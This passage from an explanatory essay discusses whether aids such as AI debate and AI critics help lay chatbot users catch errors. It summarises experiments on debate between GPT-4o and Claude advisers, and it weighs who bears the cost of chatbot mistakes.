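These rules do little for people who use chatbots privately. SpringLex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the Act's definition of a deployer, which excludes anyone using AI for "a personal non-professional activity". Someone who asks a chatbot about their own headache has no duty to check the answer, and Article 4 doesn't require anyone to teach them how.

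### Two AIs that disagree

If few private users will ever receive training, an aid built into the chatbot might help them instead. One idea is to have a second AI argue against the first and let the user decide between them. The user then only has to recognise a good objection, not come up with one.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this with 68 Americans who judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true or false. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of the scientific consensus. In some sessions they questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer about half the time. In others, two AIs argued opposite sides. All the AIs ran on GPT-4o and cited sources. The table combines the published figures to show the results for right and wrong advice separately.

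| What the judge saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser arguing for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| One adviser arguing for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |
| Two AIs arguing opposite sides | 63% | 70% |

A single AI adviser helped a lot when it was right and did slightly more damage when it was wrong. Judges whose first answer was wrong switched to the adviser's right answer 75% of the time (RAIR), but those whose first answer was right kept it only 49% of the time when the adviser argued against it (RSR). Citing sources didn't prevent this, much as a citation that seemed to fit didn't protect the physicians. The experiment can't show whether sources helped at all, because every AI cited them.

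Rahman and colleagues conclude that debate works better than a single adviser, but this depends on how often the adviser is right. On these figures, judges would answer more questions correctly with a single adviser than after a debate if the adviser were right more than about 70% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, judges would be right 79% of the time, compared with 70% after a debate. Debate does better only on questions where the adviser would have been wrong, raising the share of right final answers from 37% to 70%, and it lowers that share by 14 points on the other questions.

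Sessions averaged about 11 minutes, which is long for a question about a minor tax deduction, so debate is more suitable for doubtful or important answers than for every answer. People might trust a real chatbot more than this adviser, because the chatbot is usually right, and so lose even more when it is wrong.

Debate helped people with very different starting views by about the same amount. Sceptical judges finished at 69% and mainstream ones at 71%. The statistical models account for experience with chatbots, and for politics or place of residence, but not for schooling, so the experiment doesn't show whether debate would help less educated people as much as graduates.

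A later experiment used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and little-known topics such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people to choose between a true and a false statement. Those who read a debate improved from 41% correct to 58%. Those who questioned a single adviser, which sometimes argued for the true statement and sometimes for the false one, went from 51% to 49%.

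The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. The debate group started below 50%, the score expected from guessing, so even people who reconsidered at random would have improved. The two groups finished about nine points apart, and with fewer than 100 people in each, that gap could be due to chance.

People's confidence after a debate was more informative. Judges who read a debate were right 61% of the time overall, but 74% when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A chatbot could ask users how sure they are after seeing both sides and suggest a human expert to those who are unsure. Even confident judges were wrong about a quarter of the time, though.

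Carro and colleagues also combined the judgements of people who had read the same kind of debate. Small groups were right 62.5% of the time with simple voting and 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence. Three independent judges who were each right 61% of the time would reach about 67% by simple voting. The groups may have fallen short because their members tended to make the same mistakes, but there were only about 70 groups, so the gap could also be chance. Letting people discuss the question made no difference.

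The make-up of the group mattered more with AI judges. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in seven-member panels that mixed different models. In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, which could be due to chance. This fits the idea that discussion helps more when members have different blind spots, although people aren't copies of one another even when they went to the same university.

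An AI can also act as a critic that points out faults instead of arguing for one side. The video-rating AI did this for the teachers when it caught the mistake about DNA. Where the AI's scores hadn't been tampered with, the teachers' average error against the reference scores fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points on the five-point scale after they saw the AI's scores and reasons. However, the reference scores took the AI's comments into account, and the improvement shrinks to between 0.05 and 0.10 points when they don't. No group scored the videos twice without AI, so some of the improvement could also have come from practice.

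These aids provide objections and evidence, but the user still has to decide. Lay users of medical chatbots were hardly better than chance at filtering the chatbots' suggestions, and an aid that gives such users more to read might not help them. Judges in the COVID-19 experiment still got three in ten true-or-false questions wrong when they had a debate to consult. So far, aids seem to supplement users' knowledge more than replace it.

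### Who bears the errors

Some people object that relying on users to catch mistakes is unfair because it protects those who need it least. An accountant can spot a chatbot's mistake about tax, and a rich person can hire an accountant to check. Someone with neither the knowledge nor the money bears the cost of the mistake, and the company that made the chatbot displays a reminder to check important facts.

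Reports from users could make this worse. If graduates notice more errors, or are more willing to complain, companies will hear most about the questions graduates ask. They might fix a mistake about tax deductions for the self-employed within a week but receive no reports of one about housing benefits. Less educated users would then benefit from graduates' checking only on subjects that both groups ask about.

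The opposite worry is that demanding credentials would exclude people who know their own circumstances best. No course would have taught the fast-food seller in Kenya what customers were willing to pay for. Requiring overseers to have degrees would also exclude the bookkeeper, while admitting the historian and the physicians who accepted wrong advice. And someone who can't afford a professional might get no advice at all if barred from using a chatbot.

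Both objections seem right, but they apply to different kinds of error. The company can find out once what the exclusive-use rule says, and expecting millions of users to do so separately is wasteful and unfair. But only the user knows whether guests sleep in the room.

Reducing general errors would also narrow the gap in how many wrong answers users accept more than training everyone equally would. Suppose two people each ask a chatbot 500 questions, and it is wrong 5% of the time, or 25 times. One person catches 20% of the errors and accepts 20 wrong answers, while the other catches 40% and accepts 15. Training that raises both catch rates by 20 percentage points leaves them accepting 15 and 10, so the gap is still five. If the company instead cuts the error rate to 2%, and neither person checks less as a result, they accept eight and six, and the gap falls to two.

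Many answers depend on both a general fact and a fact about the user, so neither the company nor the user can get them right alone. Chatbots that ask users questions, as some of the medical ones did, can collect the personal facts without the user needing a degree or a course.
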